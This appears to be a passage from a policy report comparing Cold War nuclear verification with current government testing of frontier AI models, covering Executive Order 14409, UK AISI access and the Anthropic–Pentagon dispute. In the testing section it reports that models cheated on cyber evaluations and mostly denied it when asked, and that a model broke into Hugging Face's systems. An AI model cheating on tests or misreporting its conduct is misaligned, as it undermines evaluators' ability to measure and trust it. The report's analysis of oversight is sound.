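A narrow claim may also remain true but no longer be useful. Better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model within the same limit on computation, and a model can gain new abilities without another training run by using more computation when it answers questions. The parties would have to revise the question from time to time, and argue about secrets again each time they did.

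### Neutral intermediaries

A third party can inspect everything and report only whether the inspected side complied. In principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but Coe and Vaynman note that both sides must believe the third party is impartial and can keep secrets. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt that. Within an industry, who pays an auditor raises similar doubts about impartiality.

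An intermediary can also help when nobody can check the facts. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes Roger Myerson's example of a message carried by a pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or the sender never released it. That uncertainty can make the sender willing to communicate when a reliable messenger would not. An impartial mediator can create the same effect by passing on only some of what it hears.

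How much a mediator helps depends on how far the parties' interests diverge. In the worked example, when the gap between their interests is 0.1, direct talk removes 63% of the government's error and the best possible mediator removes 64%. When the gap is 0.25, direct talk removes none of the error and the best possible mediator removes 25%.

Blume and colleagues also report that an arbitrator with the power to make the decision can do even better. One such arrangement would let the developer choose any response of at least 0.1. With a gap of 0.1, the response would never be more than 0.1 from what the government wanted, and the arrangement would remove about 90% of the error.

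The rule works only if the government does not change it later. A developer that chooses a response of 0.4 reveals that the true risk is 0.5, and officials will then want to raise the response to 0.5. If the developer expects this, it will choose a lower figure. A statute or contract that prevents officials from overriding any choice above the minimum could therefore give them better information, but they would have to accept a response they knew was slightly too weak.

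### Side payments and linked issues

A party that loses from cooperation may accept it if the others compensate it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspecting state offers its rival a better settlement of their disputes in return for not arming, and withdraws the offer if it detects cheating. The reward comes out of the savings from avoiding an arms race or a war, so it can't exceed them.

A government could similarly compensate a developer for a delayed release with a purchase contract or computing time. If this halved the gap in the worked example, the developer's reports would remove 81% of the government's error instead of 63%. But paying for reassuring test results would encourage the developer to hide problems, and paying generously for each delay might encourage it to exaggerate them. Compensation also works poorly if one state expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI, because its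 rival may have nothing comparable to offer. Daley notes that such a state might refuse even an agreement that only required each side to warn the other about large training runs.

Parties can also trade concessions on different issues. For example, the United States might relax its controls on chip exports if China admitted inspectors to its data centres. This would give China something it values, but inspectors would have more computing power to monitor. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* lists the temptation to trade arms control for an adversary's concessions as a complication for new talks. Each side may hold back from an agreement that would make both safer, hoping to win something else in return.

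A linked agreement is also vulnerable to unrelated disputes. If inspections depend on a trade deal, a tariff dispute could end them even though both governments still want them. Exchanging equivalent inspections avoids this, but leaves less room to compensate a state whose data centres hold more secrets.

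## How nuclear rivals built verification before they trusted each other

The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other in the late 1980s, while each still suspected the other of cheating. They had kept an emergency hotline since 1963, but neither had let the other's officers count its missiles or measure its nuclear tests on site. By 1990, both countries had allowed both.

### From notification to inspection in Europe

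Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. It included modest confidence-building measures, which are steps that make military activity easier for others to predict or observe. States promised to announce large manoeuvres in advance, but the promise was not legally binding and covered only a strip of Soviet territory.

The next big step took eleven years. In 1983, a conference in Madrid agreed that new measures must be verifiable and cover Europe as far as the Urals. Talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, negotiators spent most of the first 18 months debating whether to adopt declarations, as the Soviet bloc wanted, or concrete measures. The Los Angeles Times (1986) credited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with breaking the deadlock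 in January 1986, when he postponed the demand to include naval activity. That September, the chief of the Soviet general staff came to Stockholm and accepted aerial inspection of Soviet territory.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Exercises covered | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Required above 17,000 troops |
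| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | By air or land, with no right of refusal |

An important test came in 1987, when the Soviet Union announced an exercise near Minsk with 15,000 men, too few to require observers. American intelligence suspected that there were more, so the United States asked to send a four-man team within 48 hours. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Soviet authorities complied almost immediately. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, writes that the reports from 18 inspections suggest a general will to follow the rules, despite occasional rumours that some visits fell short of the spirit of the rules. Eighteen inspections could hardly have ruled out a surprise attack, but Lundin sees the breakthrough as one of principle, since military establishments in several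 countries had strongly resisted any inspection.

This only loosely fits Watson's theory of starting small, in which the stakes rise steadily. Here they barely moved for a decade and then jumped. The Helsinki duties were probably too light to reveal anyone's intentions, because even a hostile state would have given up little by announcing its routine exercises. But they gave later negotiators a set of rules to tighten.

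### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Nuclear testing was a harder subject. Talks on banning underground tests failed in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil and Nikita Khrushchev would allow two or three. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had still not ratified the treaty in the mid-1980s, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

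On August 6, 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally. American officials declined to join him and suggested that small secret tests might be continuing. That October, Gorbachev's adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, proposed to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that outsiders come and check for them. The administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part, so an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), did so instead. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on May 28, 1986, and raised $1 million from foundations. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9.

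They arrived before the Soviet leadership had decided whether to allow the project. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, write that hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, objected to letting foreigners in, and that Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project. Velikhov says he answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story comes from Velikhov alone, and he may have had more official backing than it implies. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) says Velikhov sought government approval before he signed.

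The Americans set up three stations 200–300 km from the Soviet test site and later lowered their instruments into boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise. An explosion produces more high-frequency vibration than an earthquake, so analysts can tell them apart by filtering out the low frequencies. The teams also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to learn how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

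The rock in Kazakhstan weakened seismic waves much less than the rock in Nevada. At the same distance, a Soviet test should therefore give a signal more than twice as strong as an American test of equal size, and anyone who ignored this would overestimate the Soviet bomb. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the project by Амрамина and Пилипенко (2018), reports that three stations could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons. According to the same history, specialists on both sides, helped by later measurements of nuclear explosions, concluded that the Soviet Union had never broken the 150-kiloton limit at this site. Although both historians work at the institute that ran the Soviet half of the project, they include the view of seismologists who took part that experts had already known most of the results, and that the project mainly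 served to show the public and politicians what seismology could do.

Access was unequal at first. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists enter Nevada, so they had to choose station sites from American documents. Their Nevada stations began operating only in early 1988.

The project impressed Congress more than the White House. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992. The administration wanted to develop new warheads whatever the Soviet Union was doing, so better evidence of Soviet restraint gave it no reason to stop testing. Gorbachev allowed Soviet testing to resume in February 1987.

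### Measuring each other's bombs

The two governments also disagreed about how to check the 1974 limit. Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave in the ground close to the explosion and so requires foreign equipment at the test site. Most seismologists preferred to measure from a distance. CORRTEX did not work well below about 75 kilotons, so it could not verify a complete ban. Many seismologists suspected that the administration was promoting it to delay such a ban.

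At a summit in December 1987, the governments agreed to try the rival methods on real nuclear explosions. They signed detailed terms for this Joint Verification Experiment in May 1988. On August 17, Soviet scientists helped measure the yield of an American bomb in Nevada, and in September Americans did the same at the Soviet site. In a public statement on the day of the first test, President Reagan said he hoped the results would persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). A new protocol to the treaty in June 1990 allowed inspections at the explosion site and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. The two countries ratified the treaty later that year, 16 years after signing it.

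Participants valued the contact at least as much as the data. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Their fond memories are weak evidence that the experiment changed policy, but Mikhailov soon became a minister and used these contacts.

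### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspections began on July 1, 1988. In the first 60 days, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, since the Soviet Union had far more sites. Each side also measured the other's missiles and launchers, so that later inspectors could recognise a banned type without relying on the owner's figures.

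Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. At Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out every week, Soviet inspectors checked the larger departing loads with a measuring tape and a rod. At Votkinsk in Russia, the Americans planned to scan railway cars for hidden SS-20 missiles, but the scanner still did not work after a year. One American commander there said he was ["paid to be skeptical."]( ) The Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’* found that officers who still saw each other as potential enemies could work together closely.

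The treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Because this schedule was set at the start, neither side had to decide when the other had earned fewer inspections. The treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads, because American officials thought verifying this would be too intrusive.

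### The laboratories and the plutonium box

Scientists had started working on that gap before their governments did. In July 1989, Velikhov and the NRDC arranged a test on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, where a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up a nuclear warhead from 70 metres away. American negotiators had maintained that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without an intrusive search.

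From 1990 to 1993, scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories met at a series of workshops. At one in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Mikhailov that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal ran until 2013 and used up 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads. It brought in roughly $17 billion, which gave a nearly bankrupt Russia a strong reason to cooperate whether or not it trusted Washington.

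In 1996, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative to design a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. They gave up on proving that an object came from a warhead and settled for checking whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. Detectors inside a closed box would take the measurements, and inspectors outside would see only a green or red light for each check.

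The harder problem was making equipment that both sides could trust. If the IAEA supplied it, the host country would want to use secret methods to search it for spying devices, and the agency could not then be sure that the host had left it unaltered. The parties therefore decided to design, build and test the equipment together. They held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), but when the programme ended they had not finished this work or agreed when material could leave monitoring.

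*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) argues that the Trilateral Initiative ended because political will ran out before the technical and legal work was complete. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, puts more blame on the new Bush and Putin administrations in *The Trilateral Initiative*. He recalls that the two countries were close to agreeing on a model text in November 2001, and that the final joint report found no technical obstacle. Money was probably not decisive, since one unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year. In 2002 the governments declared the project a success and left its use to later agreements with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports that negotiations on those agreements never took place. American and Russian laboratories kept working on a prototype until 2010 and demonstrated it to the satisfaction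 of Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

### Two treaties of 1972

The Soviet Union broke two treaties from 1972, neither of which gave other members a right to inspect. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required countries to place early-warning radars along their borders, facing outward, but the Soviet Union built one deep in Siberia. It was too big to hide, and the United States complained. In 1987 Velikhov took an American delegation there, including three members of Congress. Some had feared that the radar was meant to direct a missile defence. The visitors concluded that it was unsuitable for that, but its location still violated the treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and demolition began.

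The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed, was much harder to detect. Wasil and colleagues explain that members of the Biological Weapons Convention share information voluntarily and are supposed to deal with suspicions through consultation. But a biological laboratory can do banned work without looking unusual from outside, and a government willing to break the treaty was also willing to lie about it in consultations.

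Adding checks later proved difficult. The United States rejected one proposed verification method because it feared the method would expose proprietary information. Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme, since much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. But without inspections, the other members had little besides intelligence and luck to help them detect it.

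### Experience, agreements and Gorbachev

The successes don't show that experience has to come before formal agreement. The seismologists went to Kazakhstan under a signed contract, though not one between governments. The Joint Verification Experiment had its own written terms and supported a treaty that was already 14 years old. INF inspectors visited each other's bases under a treaty. Narrow written deals let the two sides gain experience, and in nuclear testing that experience helped them accept stricter terms.

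Gorbachev may explain more than either. He took power in March 1985, before the breakthroughs of 1986 to 1990. He made his first concession on the Stockholm talks months before any American seismologist arrived, so the seismic project cannot have caused it. Perhaps he would have accepted inspections anyway, and the scientists were among the first to benefit. The Trilateral Initiative stalled under new presidents even though the scientists kept working, which also suggests that leaders matter more than instruments.

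However, Gorbachev doesn't explain everything. The Madrid conference had already extended the zone to the Urals in 1983, and Soviet and American scientists were discussing arms control before von Hippel had heard of Gorbachev. If Velikhov's story is accurate, a project already under way also made it harder for Gorbachev to retreat. We can't determine how much each factor contributed from one Cold War with one such leader. Most plausibly, leaders decide whether to agree, and earlier technical work determines how much they can agree on before the chance passes. Mayhew draws much the same lesson from the Trilateral Initiative.

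Decades of inspections did not produce lasting trust. Americans and Russians inspected each other's nuclear forces for much of the period from 1988 until the pandemic. Russia then refused to resume inspections, and in February 2023 it suspended the New START treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could still properly check the other's compliance.

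### How far the comparison reaches AI

Amodo, a hardware firm building AI verification tools, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. That experiment settled how to measure a limit both sides had accepted years before, and the United States and China have no such limit on AI. The NRDC project is closer to the present situation. A country that had already stopped testing invited outsiders to confirm it, without a treaty and at little cost. Anthropic could similarly let outsiders confirm that it has delayed training its next model. The Reagan administration's response suggests that this would not sway a competitor determined to continue.

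Owners and inspectors would both have to trust a device that monitors AI chips, as with the plutonium box. Harack points out that both sides can read an inspection program line by line and design it to retain nothing, which is impossible with a human inspector. But he doubts that today's commercial protections would withstand a determined great power.

The nuclear precedent is weaker where private companies are involved. Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, which could order their own bases to open. Even the plant in Utah, which a private contractor ran, made missile parts for the federal government. An AI developer has competitors, outside customers and trade secrets, so the American objection to biological inspections may be a better guide to how the industry will respond.

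AI chips are also more like laboratory equipment than missiles. The SS-20 missile had no civilian use, so the superpowers could ban it outright and inspectors only had to look for it. Because AI chips have ordinary uses, an inspector has to find out what they are being used for.

Deleting a model's weights is also much harder to verify than destroying missiles, because an inspector who watches a company delete them can't tell whether copies exist elsewhere. In the summer of 1988, INF inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty, and other teams watched missiles being destroyed.

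AI also changes faster than the weapons that nuclear treaties covered. A limit of 150 kilotons meant the same thing in 1990 as it had in 1974, and seismometers stayed useful because an explosion shakes the ground whatever the design of the bomb. But inspectors may learn little about one generation of AI models from a test written for the previous one. The Trilateral Initiative spent six years on an instrument and didn't finish it. A project of that length ending now would have begun in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3.

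## Government testing of unreleased models

The American and British governments already test AI models before public release, though there is no treaty and no law requires developers to take part. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

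### How a test works

Testing begins only if the developer agrees to it. A federal framework that agencies completed in August 2026 is also meant to let American developers ask the government whether a model still in development is capable enough to need special handling.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If the ordinary version refused to help with a cyberattack, testers would know that the refusal works, but not what an attacker could do after getting around it. But the version without safeguards could also do the most harm if it leaked, so a developer needs more trust to hand it over.

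CAISI's tests focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. AISI has described one of its cyber tests, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved the test. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in just over five hours without human help.

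AISI called this result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. But the simulated network had no human defenders, which made the attack easier than many real ones. If a model can solve a test the first time AISI uses it, the test can't measure how much stronger the next model is, so AISI will need a harder one.

Testers also have to look at how a model got its result. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A model that cheats can get a high score without the skill the test is meant to measure. Similarly, the researcher Sayash Kapoor says that a tester who checks only that an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

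Experts from across the US government can join CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer may learn less than these experts do, because the June executive order tells agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate." The public has learned very little since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments that month.

No published rule sets out what happens after a bad test result. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements." The company can fix the problem, delay the launch, restrict the model to a few customers or release it anyway. CAISI has no power to stop a release, but other officials may try to, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

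### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. They promised the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

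CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described the centre as the industry's primary government contact for testing.

About a month later, that role was in doubt. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. White House officials also told the centre to take down its May announcement. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

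### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting Cairncross and other officials. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was very useful for making biological weapons but poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

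Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It had to let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

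The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. They are also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order's wording.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a launch. He also said the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, not for incremental updates. The shorter window suits developers, but testers may struggle to build anything new in it, since AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

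The order calls for protecting confidentiality and intellectual property, but its final section creates no new right that a company could enforce in court against the government. If a tester leaked a developer's secrets, the company would have to rely on another law or a separate contract. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models could become targets for hackers.

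Section 3 may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system without existing statutory authority or a new law.

An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was ready by its August 1 deadline. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News.

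On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies were already using the process by then. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google was taking part while limiting its new model to a set of trusted cyber defenders.

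### How voluntary the process is

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch in July.

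The government also gained a say over who could use the strongest cyber models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the members of their early-access programmes themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that the government now had to approve the members, although the White House still called participation voluntary.

The Center for American Progress is a strong critic of the administration and bases its argument on a few months of events. Still, "licensing" seems a fairer description of those months than "voluntary." *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a December article on proposed legislation, takes a similar view, arguing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

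An actual licensing law would at least set criteria and allow appeals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and that nobody could easily tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Pentagon was already trying to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

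Such pressure also makes a developer's cooperation less informative. If OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because it feared export controls, officials learned little about whether it would hold back a risky model without that pressure.

### Britain's access to American models

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

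A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies."

The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, those agencies will want to repair the flaws before more people can find them. But AISI tests models for Britain, a close ally with its own systems to repair. Kelly reported that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so American testers could go first without shutting Britain out, as long as they left AISI some time before launch.

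Anthropic appeared to be following the request. It announced that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The British government's public reply was mild, saying that AISI was still working closely with Washington and the developers, and that "no country can tackle [AI's risks] alone". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of leading models.

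Ministers lobbied privately to keep AISI's pre-release access to models. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of weeks of work with the US government and the companies to preserve it. On October 12 he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites The Telegraph's report that the White House had reversed its position after his lobbying.

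In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan describes a long-standing relationship with Washington built on trust, but says that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." AISI's voluntary agreements are with developers, who can't promise that their own governments won't intervene.

### Who the testers answer to

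CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, moved closer to the White House that autumn. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

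In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* followed with an account from two former officials, who said the centre was reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings would be softened, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Neither news report describes anyone changing a result, but outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did, because the centre no longer publishes its assessments. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

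It makes sense to keep parts of a cyber test secret, because a detailed account could help attackers. But AISI published the outcome of a sensitive test in its announcement about Zero Energy. CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable's safeguards in June reached the public through Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the executive order's process. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials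 would still make the final decision.

There are no public criteria for trusted partners. Under the second change, NIST would publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which already has contracts with them. They could catch technical errors, but would do less to reassure a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, such as Anthropic. Their work would also take up some of a 30-day window, which the proposal considers manageable. Publishing criteria would be simpler and might do more for trust, because a rejected organisation could use them to challenge the decision. Under the present secrecy, for example, Conner says the administration could give early access to the Republican National Committee and refuse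 it to the Democratic one without anyone else knowing.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was unreleased, as Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* notes.

The executive order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so there is no date to count from if a developer plans to keep a model for its own staff. The company can still ask officials about a model under development, and CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, but officials see such a model only if the company chooses to show it. The company can use the model to write software or help build its successor without showing it to officials. Stricter tests at release would also give companies more reason to keep their strongest models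 internal.

A model can also change after it is tested. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that further training can alter a model's abilities without taking it over a threshold based on computing power. The article recommends using any threshold, public or classified, only as a first screen. Officials would also test for dangerous abilities, watch for significant later changes and collect incident reports.

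In December, Congress began considering ways to close the gap. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, which would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

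Only the SAFE draft has support from both parties, and just one Republican backs it. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

Testing before internal use would also need a clear starting point, because a developer produces many intermediate versions of a model during training. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research could provide one. Government testers could examine the model during that period if the company gave them access.

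### What repeated testing has shown about trust

Developers have given CAISI unprotected versions of their models, which suggests they trust its staff to handle them carefully. OpenAI has also publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Its motives may be mixed, since some analysts think companies worry that the security agencies would slow their releases. But OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for a stronger CAISI if it thought the centre was incompetent or leaked secrets.

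It is harder to say what officials have learned about the developers. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not how many found a serious problem or how the companies responded. As in Kydd's model, good behaviour reveals little without a real temptation to cheat, and a company that submits ten models and never has to change its plans hasn't faced much temptation. Officials would learn more if they found a dangerous flaw and the company gave up revenue to fix it without being threatened.

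Good relations with testers also don't guarantee good relations with the rest of the government. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, restricted the model three days after the launch. The earlier tests may still have helped end the dispute, since CAISI could examine the new safeguards within the 18 days that the controls lasted.

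A confidential record of what each test found and how the company responded would make the experience gained from testing more useful, because CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and its next one may have had no dealings with these companies.

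## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's existing models while CAISI was testing the company's new ones. The US military had used Claude since 2024. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to national security after the two disagreed about how the military could use the models.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding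 to fire. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

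The Pentagon thought a private company should not decide how the military operates. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which makes this case well, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him officials would have to call the company for permission to go beyond one of its limits. Anthropic was offering an exception, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in military decisions.

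On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The penalty and the lawsuits

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

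A supply-chain risk is, roughly, the danger that someone will tamper with a product its buyer depends on. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws. The main evidence was a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* reproduces the email, which asked for only one more change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on bulk data collection.

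Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and one of the designations. Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government.

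The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The Pentagon therefore continued replacing Claude, mainly with models from OpenAI and Google. MeriTalk reported that it had finished about two-thirds of the work by June.

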